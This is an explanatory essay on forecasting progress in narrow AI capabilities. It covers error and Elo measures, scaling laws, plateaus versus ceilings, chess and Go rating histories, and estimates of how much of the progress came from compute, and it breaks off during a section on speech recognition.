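# How predictable is progress on narrow AI capabilities, and can the limits of specialised systems be anticipated?

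## What narrow capabilities are and how their progress is measured

A narrow AI capability is the ability to do one well-defined task, with one agreed measure of success. Examples include playing chess, transcribing recorded speech, predicting the folded shape of a protein and answering a fixed set of examination questions. Researchers have kept scores on some of these tasks for decades. Can they use past progress on a task to predict future progress, and can they know in advance the level at which progress will stop?

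The word "narrow" is used in contrast to "general". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by how well they perform and how many tasks they cover. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks.) Their narrow category is for systems that do a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", such as the chess programs Deep Blue and Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Language models appear in both categories. In September 2023, they rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as beginners in general ability, but rated the best language models one level higher in the narrow category for short essays and simple coding.

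A narrow capability can therefore belong to either a specialised system or a general model. A specialised system, such as a chess engine, is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A general model, usually a language model, is trained on broad data, but its score on one task can be tracked in the same way as a chess engine's rating.

The line between narrow and general-purpose systems is not sharp. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to any two-way split and propose five levels of breadth instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists self-driving cars as narrow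 systems, although driving combines many tasks and has no single agreed measure of success. For predicting progress, having a consistent record of scores matters more than whether a system is classed as narrow or general-purpose.

### Accuracy and error

The simplest measure is the error rate, which is the share of cases a system gets wrong; accuracy is the share it gets right. Suppose a program for labelling photographs improves over four years as follows.

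| Year | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 500 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 125 |

The error halves every year, but the line on a graph of accuracy flattens, so progress seems to be levelling off. Plotting the error on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, puts the same four results on a straight line. A plateau is a period in which the measured score hardly improves, whatever the cause, and this one results only from the choice of axis.

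People sometimes mistake shrinking gains in accuracy for slowing progress. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as it approaches that limit. Constantin (2017), on the blog srconstantin, first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim. She noted that results in the ImageNet image-classification competition had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012, when measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate.

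The low end of a scale can also mislead, because random guessing can score well above zero. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a test with two equally common answers, where guessing earns 50%. A score of 60% on such a test is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Which scale is the right one depends on what the user wants from the system. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, imagine two software engineers who work with the same coding assistants. One engineer checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct at each check. Her measure stops at 100%, and after a while better assistants make little difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest job that an assistant can finish with tolerable reliability, and that measure has no top. If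 a job consists of *n* independent steps, each with error probability ε, then the length at which the assistant succeeds with probability *q* is

*n* = log *q* / log(1 − ε), or approximately −ln *q* / ε.

A system with a 1% error rate per step has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 0.5% it can complete about 138 steps with the same odds, and at 0.25% about 277. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step looks trivial to an engineer who checks the work often, but it doubles the length of the job that a colleague who rarely checks can give the system at the same odds of success.

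### Elo ratings

Games have no error rate of this kind, because the result depends on the opponent. Players and programs instead receive an Elo rating, a number on a scale of playing strength. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.50. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91, 600 about 0.97 and 800 about 0.99.

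As with the photographs, the same progress can look different on different measures. If a program gains 200 Elo points every few years against an opponent who never improves, its rating will rise in a straight line while its share of game points flattens. As Fogelson and colleagues explain, the rating is a logarithm of an underlying strength, and each player's chance of winning is that player's share of the two players' combined strength. A 400-point lead means ten times the opponent's strength, which gives a chance of 10/11, or about 0.91. Steady gains in Elo therefore multiply strength by a constant factor. Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable, so a chess program's rating against other programs does not translate directly into a rating against people.

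### Training loss and task scores

Developers of modern systems, which learn from data, track two measures that are easy to confuse. The training loss is a model's average error on the objective it learns from. For most language models, that objective is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The task score is the model's result on the task people care about, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves.

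Loss is the more regular of the two. Researchers commonly relate it to compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system. Because compute varies so enormously, they count it in tenfold steps, or orders of magnitude. A fitted formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size is a scaling law, and it usually takes the form of a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For training loss *L* and compute *C* a common form is

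*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α),

where *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The term *E* stands for the irreducible error: the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the information given. Only the part of the loss above *E* shrinks along the power law.

But nobody can tell from a model's loss what it can do. Fogelson and colleagues give a simplified account of how loss relates to the share of answers a model gets right. If *L* is the loss minus its irreducible part, the model produces each correct token with a probability of about e^(−*L*). If a full answer needs *T* correct tokens, and the tokens are assumed to be independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−*LT*). For an answer of 100 tokens, the model almost never succeeds when *L* is 0.1, but it succeeds 37% of the time at 0.01, about 90% at 0.001 and about 99% at 0.0001. Although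 *L* falls by the same factor at every step, the score stays near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a maximum. Analysts often fit S-curves to test scores and use the fitted maximum to predict where progress will end. This maximum is an estimate and can be wrong. The fitted maxima in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) include 94% for one test and an impossible 104% for a programming test scored out of 100.

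On the same account, once errors are rare, halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss. Using the scaling law associated with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that one halving takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Three halvings, as in the table of photographs, would take about 700,000 times the compute under such a law if nothing else improved. So a straight line on a logarithmic graph of error does not mean that each step takes the same amount of compute. In practice, something else usually does improve. Improvement that remains when compute and data are held fixed is called algorithmic progress, for example when a better training procedure reaches a better score with the same compute and data.

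### Three ways to predict

One way to forecast progress is to extrapolate past scores over calendar time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) calls trend extrapolation the most widely used statistical technique in forecasting. The best-known example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. In its generalised form, a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model this as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is the average improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested the model on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed.

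Even if the trend is real, such a forecast loses precision quickly. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the expected squared error in the simplest case as *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*), where *K*² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated slope. With five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the typical error one year ahead. The formula also assumes that whatever drove the trend, such as spending, hardware and the supply of new ideas, continues at the same pace.

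Another approach is to relate performance to an input and extend that relation. In manufacturing, Wright's law is a power law which holds that unit cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. In AI, the input is usually compute. The forecaster must assume that the relation, including the methods behind it, will stay constant. They must also estimate how much of the input there will be, but need not assume that it will keep growing at its old rate.

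When an input such as compute grows at a steady rate, extrapolating progress over time and predicting it from the input give the same answer, as Lafond and colleagues show, so we cannot tell from past data which method is better founded. Suppose that a program gains 100 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that compute has grown tenfold every two years, so the program has gained 50 points a year. If the next tenfold increase takes four years, extrapolating over time still gives a forecast of 50 points a year, while the relation with compute gives 25.

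The remaining option is to ask people, through surveys, interviews, forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. People can take account of things missing from past data series, such as an unpublished method. This approach assumes that judgement which served people in earlier cases will serve them in the new one, and that the question means the same thing to everyone who answers it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that in surveys about general AI, the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Questions about a narrow task with an agreed measure are less open to this problem, and others can check the answers. Probability forecasts are usually checked with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,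 which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A discontinuity is a jump in progress above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a worked example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. The result depends on the curve chosen to represent the earlier trend. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities against linear or exponential growth, but none against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens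 faster than an exponential one.

### Plateaus and ceilings

A ceiling is a level that performance cannot exceed. The test, the task or the method in use may set that level, and the practical consequences differ greatly depending on which one does.

If a test's answer key is wrong for 4 questions in every 100, a system that answers every question correctly will score 96%. A system that scores higher has matched some of the key's mistakes, either by learning them or by luck. This ceiling is a flaw in the test, and correcting the key removes it. A test can also become saturated well before scores reach any ceiling, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems near its top score. On 200 questions, a system with a true error rate of 1.4% will make about three mistakes and one with a rate of 1.1% about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is why *When AI Benchmarks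 Plateau* (2026) distinguishes saturation from complete mastery of the task.

A task can also have its own ceiling, which depends on the information available. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time and nothing is known about a throw beforehand, the best policy is always to predict heads, which will be wrong for 30% of throws. That 30% is irreducible error, which neither more compute nor a better program can lower. Filming the coin in the air might allow better predictions, but that would be a different task with a different ceiling.

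An example of a ceiling of the method is a map with a cluster of red dots and a ring of blue dots around it. A program that can draw only one straight line can never separate the colours, however long it trains, but one that can draw a circle separates them perfectly. The dots and the scoring are the same in both cases, so the limit comes from the method.

When the best score on a test stops rising, the scores alone do not reveal the cause. If the best score has stood at 94% for three years, the answer key may be wrong for the remaining 6% of questions, or those questions may omit information that any solver would need. The current method may have reached its limit. There may also be no ceiling nearby, and the score may be flat because developers stopped adding compute or lost interest in the test, or because the scale compresses differences near the top.

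Researchers need evidence from outside the record of scores to distinguish these explanations for a plateau at 94%. They can recheck the disputed answers, work out the best result that the available information allows, increase compute without changing the method, or try a different method on the same questions. If a different method scores 97%, neither the test nor the task was limiting scores to 94%. If it also stops at 94%, the cause remains unclear, because the two methods may share a weakness.

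## Chess and Go: the longest records

Chess has the longest record of any narrow AI capability. Programs have played complete games since about 1957, and researchers have rated most of them on the Elo scale, first from games against people and later from games against one another. The record for Go starts about a decade later and is patchier. Both games have fixed rules and an undisputed result, so past progress should predict future progress in them if it does anywhere.

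### The chess ratings

The most consistent series comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed. Its leading program had a rating of 1631 in 1984 and 3558 in July 2020, a gain of a little over 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the year-end leaders from 1984 to 2018, assumes a linear trend in Elo, and finds no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. (AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia and did not verify them.)

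The largest departure from the line came in 2008, when the top rating was about four years' worth of progress ahead of it. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time as the association moved some of its programs to a much faster computer. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the two effects. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points when the computers changed, which looks like the effect of the hardware. But two other rating lists that had not changed their machines also recorded a large jump around then, so part of the jump came from better programs.

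Grace also noticed that, after decades of smooth progress, top ratings hardly moved between 2008 and 2013. Over a longer period, growth stayed close to its earlier rate. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year, compared with the 50 a year that Grace gives for 1985 to 2007. Extending the trend of the previous twenty years would therefore have given a roughly correct forecast, whereas a line fitted only to the five flat years, which could easily have been mistaken for a ceiling, would have missed several hundred points of progress.

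Ratings have continued to rise since then. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish, an open-source program, has passed 3700 on that site's computer list, and another list, Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, places Stockfish 19 at 3905. These figures come from separate pools of players, so they can't simply extend the Swedish series. Pohl now calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks the numbers have had no human equivalent since programs became superhuman.

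*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers a longer period. It uses ratings for programs from 1957 to 2019, based on games against people up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that, and finds an average gain of 37.6 Elo a year. Grace puts the gain over four decades at around 50 a year, and reports that L. Stephen Coles had calculated about 40 in 1994. The gap between 37.6 and 50 adds up to about 120 points over a decade. So even in chess, the trend is regular but its exact rate is uncertain, because the estimate depends on which programs, opponents and machines are included.

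### How much of the gain came from compute

Thompson and colleagues also estimated how much compute each chess program used, measured in positions examined per second. Compute grew by 38% a year, and a tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo. Since log₁₀ 1.38 is about 0.14, compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and

0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 Elo a year.

That is about 90% of the total gain of 37.6 points a year, so better programs account for fewer than 4 points a year. In the regression, differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in ratings.

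This attribution is less secure than the 88% makes it look, because compute and algorithms improved over the same years. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds only 120 Elo, and that better algorithms add 17 Elo a year regardless of compute. With compute growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, hardware also adds about 17 Elo a year. A plot of ratings against compute would then show a gain of 34 Elo for every 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about 240 per tenfold increase, with the points almost exactly on a line. The whole gain would seem to come from compute, although half comes from algorithms. Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, since more efficient code examines more positions on the same machine.

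Two rising series can correlate even when they are unrelated, so Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis on changes from one data point to the next. The chess estimate fell from 242 to 93 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. At the lower estimate, compute would contribute about 13 Elo a year. The researchers point out, fairly, that this is a severe test, because it picks up only immediate effects, and programmers may need years to make good use of a faster machine. Their evidence that compute causes improvement comes mostly from experiments by engineers in each field. Those experiments establish that more compute makes a chess program stronger, but not how much of the historical gain came from compute.

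Testing one program at different speeds is a better way to separate the effects of hardware and software. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine per move, and matched the results to the home computers of earlier years. He found that on an ordinary 1997 computer, Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue defeated that year. Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer, and the programs then available for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006. An earlier version of Hippke's experiment put the necessary machine at 1994, the date that Thompson and colleagues cite. Matching speeds to years is uncertain by a factor of a few, so both dates are approximate. With either date, better programs provided about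 as much improvement as a decade of hardware progress.

Hippke's figures also show that the Elo gained from extra compute depends on how strong the program already is. Starting from the strongest setting, the first four halvings of compute lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 97 points in total, while the last three lowered it by 813. That is roughly 80 Elo per tenfold change in compute at the top and 900 at the bottom. Grace describes a similar pattern in the 1970s, when Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Each extra level of look-ahead added about 200 points up to a rating of about 2000, and less beyond that. Grace cites an estimate that an extra level takes about six times the speed, so 200 points per level is about 257 per tenfold increase. The historical average of 242 may therefore reflect the path that chess programs happened to take, with better algorithms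 arriving as the returns to hardware shrank.

In a second experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old program needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while good home computers had become about 8 times faster over that period. He concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms explain the rest. Counting doublings gives a similar split, with three from hardware and the equivalent of five from software. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ at tournament speed.

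Grace similarly attributes about half of chess progress in the decades before 2013 to hardware, though she describes her estimates as very noisy.

| Estimate | Period | Share of the gain due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, ratings against compute | 1957–2019 | about 90% |
| Thompson and colleagues, changes in ratings against changes in compute | 1957–2019 | about 35%, very uncertain |
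| Grace | four decades to 2013 | about half, very uncertain |
| Hippke, old and new program compared | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |

The comparisons on equal hardware are more trustworthy here than the regression on historical ratings because only they vary compute and program separately. The split between compute and algorithms matters for a forecast only once progress in one of them slows down. If compute had stopped growing, the 90% figure would imply less than 40 Elo of further progress in a decade, while Grace's figures would imply about 250.

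### Two chess forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. The forecast took 39 years to come true. The programs of 1957 had a rating of perhaps 800 and Kasparov's was about 2850, so reaching his level in ten years would have required a gain of some 200 Elo a year, more than five times the rate that followed. Simon and Newell could not have made this calculation, because barely one complete program existed and there was no trend to extend.

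The Deep Blue team had decades of results to work from. When planning the hardware for the match against Kasparov, they expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo. Thompson and colleagues, who quote this figure, estimated 242 from the full record a quarter of a century later. The team's prediction was also easier to make than Simon and Newell's, because they were building the machine and knew how much faster it would be. Their success is only a weak check on the figure of 200, because Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, and a one-point margin over six games is compatible with a wide range of ratings.

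The victory removed the main goal of computer chess, but ratings kept rising at about the same rate. Thompson and colleagues find that spending on the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, but cheaper chips and better programs helped sustain the gains.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players have ranks instead of a single numerical rating. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then continue from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A stronger player can give a weaker one extra stones at the start as a handicap, about one stone for each amateur rank of difference.

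By this measure, Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. Progress was much less steady than in chess. In the Ing Challenge, which offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players at ever smaller handicaps, the record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it did not change for three years. The data are also worse, because computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* mixes ranks from several national systems and includes programs run on anything from a laptop to a large cluster.

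Thompson and colleagues converted the ranks into Elo and found a gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s. From 1990, when adequate data on compute begin, the compute used by Go programs almost doubled every year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 Elo. The similarity to the 242 for chess is probably a coincidence, because the two games use different ratings and measures of compute. In Go, compute accounts for only 49% of the variation in strength. However, the Go estimate holds up much better than the chess one under the stricter test on changes, falling only to 209.

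That average includes a period, from about 2000 to 2006, when faster processors did little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but a Go player has far more moves to choose from, so looking ahead becomes unmanageable much sooner. Go programs were also poor at judging which side was winning. In 2006 programmers introduced a method, now usually called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many games from a position and concentrates on the moves that do best. More compute then helped again. From late 2014 programmers added neural networks, which had another large effect. Someone who measured the effect of compute in 2005 would have forecast very little progress from faster machines, and would have been wrong within a year or two.

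### Forecasts about Go

In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one.

Extrapolating from the strength of Go programs in 1997 gives a far closer estimate than Hut's century. At the end of that year, three strong young Taiwanese players each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, a handicap of 11 stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which puts it at about 6 kyu on computer-go.info's scale. On the same scale, a top professional is equal to an amateur 9 dan, 14 stones higher. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in about 2011. This estimate is five years too early, and it uses a rate that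 Grace measured later. Hut was presumably judging how hard the game looked, and Go did look hopeless for the methods of 1997.

Forecasts made closer to the event were more mixed. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay Brundage wrote on the eve of the match against Lee, collects several. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that victory was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take at most five years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would surpass the best human players in 2015, which was one year too early.

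Yamashita's forecast is the strongest support for trend extrapolation in this history, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Brundage notes that progress, measured by the highest rank on the KGS Go server, slowed in the years after the forecast. If Yamashita had repeated the exercise in 2014, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate. Progress then sped up sharply just before AlphaGo's first victory became public. This is also a single forecast, and people remember it because it was right. The other forecasts are no better as a sample, because nobody had surveyed Go experts systematically. Coulom's estimate of a decade therefore does not show what the field believed.

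### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat its first professional, the European champion Fan Hui, by five games to nil. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage argues that comparisons with earlier programs should adjust for hardware, data and effort, and that much of the jump disappears when they do.

Brundage's case is strongest on hardware. DeepMind had published ratings for many versions of AlphaGo. The smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The added hardware alone raised the rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage knew of no earlier Go program that had used nearly as much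 hardware.

AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas Facebook's rival program had one or two and most others were built by individuals, pairs or university groups. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games, which Brundage suspected might account for part of its strength. He suggested testing how well the program would do if it learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind did this the next year and showed that superhuman play does not require human games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a version trained entirely by self-play won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

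Some of the jump remains unexplained. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly held a rank of 7 dan on the KGS server. If a top professional is worth 9 dan, and if KGS ranks are comparable, the old rate of a stone a year would have brought programs to Lee's level in early 2018. On those assumptions AlphaGo was about two years early, in line with Brundage's guess of "a few years". Hardware also doesn't fully explain the program's strength. AlphaGo's neural networks, playing without any tree search, beat earlier programs that did search. The largest version used 40 or 280 times as much compute as the smallest, depending on which kind of processor one counts. At the historical 246 Elo per tenfold increase, this should have added 400 to 600 points, but the actual gain was over 800. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that DeepMind had found a way to get more strength from each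 unit of compute.

The adjustment is also hard to use in a forecast. It explains the jump by a sudden increase in people and machines, which was unknown in 2014. Brundage reports that game-AI experts meeting around that time agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company would speed up progress. They were right, but to forecast the date they would also have needed to know that such an effort was coming.

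### Crossing the human range

Another measure of the pace of progress is how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, which AI Impacts has estimated for several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to above the best human rating | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | beginner to above the best human | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
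| StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| Backgammon | beginner to superhuman | about 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The dates are less certain than they appear. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The paper ends the period in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a higher rating than any human. Ending it with Deep Blue's match would shorten it to 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measures progress up to high professional level, not the best player in the world. The backgammon figure, from Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), is rough. For image labelling, AI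 Impacts compares people with and without training in the task, a much smaller gap than the one between a novice and a world champion.

The width of the human range depends heavily on which humans one includes. A reader of Grace's 2015 essay objected that the difference between a beginner and a champion comes largely from practice, so a program's slow climb from one level to the other may reflect how much people can learn more than how slowly machines improve. The chess ratings support this objection. Programs gained about 2,100 Elo over the 49 years. At an even pace, they would have taken about 33 years to get from 800 to 2200, which AI Impacts gives as professional level, and another 16 to pass through the professional range. Go programs passed through that range far faster, with less than two years between the first win over a professional on equal terms and the victory over Ke Jie. Progress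 can therefore be steady for thirty years and still lead very quickly from the first program that can challenge a professional to one that no professional can beat.

### How rare are large jumps?

AI Impacts looked for sharp breaks from past progress in 38 technical trends, including bridge spans, explosives, chess ratings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve trends had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equalled more than a century of progress at the old rate. Ten events caused these jumps, since one event could affect several trends. Chess ratings had no jump equal to even ten years of progress. Go was not among the completed cases, so the study does not show whether AlphaGo was such a break.

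About 1.4% of new data points in these trends brought a jump of this size. If a task had one new record a year and the same odds applied to each, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about 13%. For an ordinary trend the figure is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain a break. A forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that a jump of a century will not happen. But smaller breaks can still upset a plan. If AlphaGo arrived two years early, that was enough to do so, though far too small to count as a discontinuity on this scale.

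### What board games can stand for

Chess and Go became favourite test cases partly because success in them is easy to measure, which makes them an unusual sample. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. Her example was speech recognition, where it is easier to score a program in one specific setting than to find out how many settings it works well in. Even within a game, ratings can miss important weaknesses. Players have found ways to beat Go programs that are otherwise far stronger than any human.

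Board games also lack several obstacles found in other tasks. The rules determine the result of every game, so nobody has to judge it, and a program can generate as much practice as its owners can pay for. A program that transcribes speech needs recordings and someone to check the words. Chess and Go programs can also use extra compute to examine more positions and find better moves, which has no close equivalent in labelling a photograph. Ratings have no fixed maximum to flatten the curve, although perfect play must have some unknown rating.

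The link with compute also appears outside games. Thompson and colleagues examined temperature forecasts by the US weather service, whose average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a reduction of about a third of a degree. In the stricter test on changes, the effect was about a fifth of a degree for forecasts three days ahead, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero for four to seven days ahead. Like the games, weather forecasting has a readily available and indisputable score, in this case the next day's temperature. Grace cautioned in 2015 that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they "could easily all be exceptions".

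## Speech, images, protein structure and software: plateaus and changes of pace

Chess ratings rose so evenly that a forecaster with twenty years of data could have extended the trend and been roughly right. Progress on many other tasks has been less even. The error rate in transcribing telephone calls hardly changed for most of the 2000s, and then a new method cut it by about a third. Image classification and protein structure prediction had similar sudden improvements. Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling more than twice as fast as before. This section examines what someone extending the trend would have predicted just before each of these changes, and whether they could have known better.

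### Telephone speech before 2010

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The most studied recordings come from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 paper that reported an error rate of about 50% on these calls, down from around 70% in earlier work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested systems on conversations of this kind, so later results are public.

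In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) argued that speech recognition had stopped progressing. By his account, accuracy on conversation reached 80% in 2001 and then stopped improving, while people could reach 98%. More data and computing power had made no difference, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who checked again in 2006 found the same. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere. Fortner thought computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it much better. People had once expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but he thought artificial intelligence would have to come first.

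People well outside the field read the essay. Econlib (2010), an economics blog, drew the wider lesson that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* rejected the claim that speech recognition was dead but called the analysis thorough. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay "poorly informed" and objected that a technology can fall far short of science fiction without being dead. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether accuracy would improve.

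Fortner got at least one detail wrong. He says that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but IBM researchers later used test sets from 2003 and 2004. His description of a plateau seems fair. The cause is less clear, because the flat scores after DARPA left may partly have reflected a lack of effort.

Specialists had disagreed for years about the prospects for speech recognition. In the 1990s, Levinson's *Speech recognition technology* introduced two papers which argued that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that small improvements would close the gap. Levinson thought the gap was much larger and that closing it would take a revolution in thinking.

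### The arrival of neural networks

Speech recognisers of the time measured the sound about every 10 milliseconds. An acoustic model estimated how well each measurement matched each possible speech sound, a language model estimated how likely each sequence of words was, and a search procedure looked for the words that best fitted both. The acoustic model used Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a blend of bell-shaped distributions. Around 2010, researchers replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network, a program with many layers of simple units whose connections change during training. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, point out that the rest of the system could stay, so developers still benefited from decades of earlier work.

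*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compared the two versions on telephone calls from a 2003 test. The error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older system went through each recording only once and did not adapt to the speaker. More elaborate earlier systems did better, so the initial gain over the best earlier results was probably smaller. By 2013 the reduction in errors on Switchboard had passed 40%. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field.

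Levinson and his opponents were each partly right. Small improvements to the old acoustic models had not closed the gap, and progress resumed only with a different kind of model. But the new model replaced just one component of a familiar design and involved no new theory of language. Fortner's claim that computers would first have to understand what people say was wrong for this task.

Fortner might have seen the break coming. According to Seide, researchers showed in 2010, the year of Fortner's essay, that the new combination worked. An earlier test, with much less training data, had already cut errors by 16%. But neural networks were then an old idea with a poor reputation. In a comment on the Language Log article, Athanassios Protopapas recalled that engineers at the research company BBN almost laughed him out of the room at a job interview in 1996 when he said he wanted to work on neural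 networks for speech.

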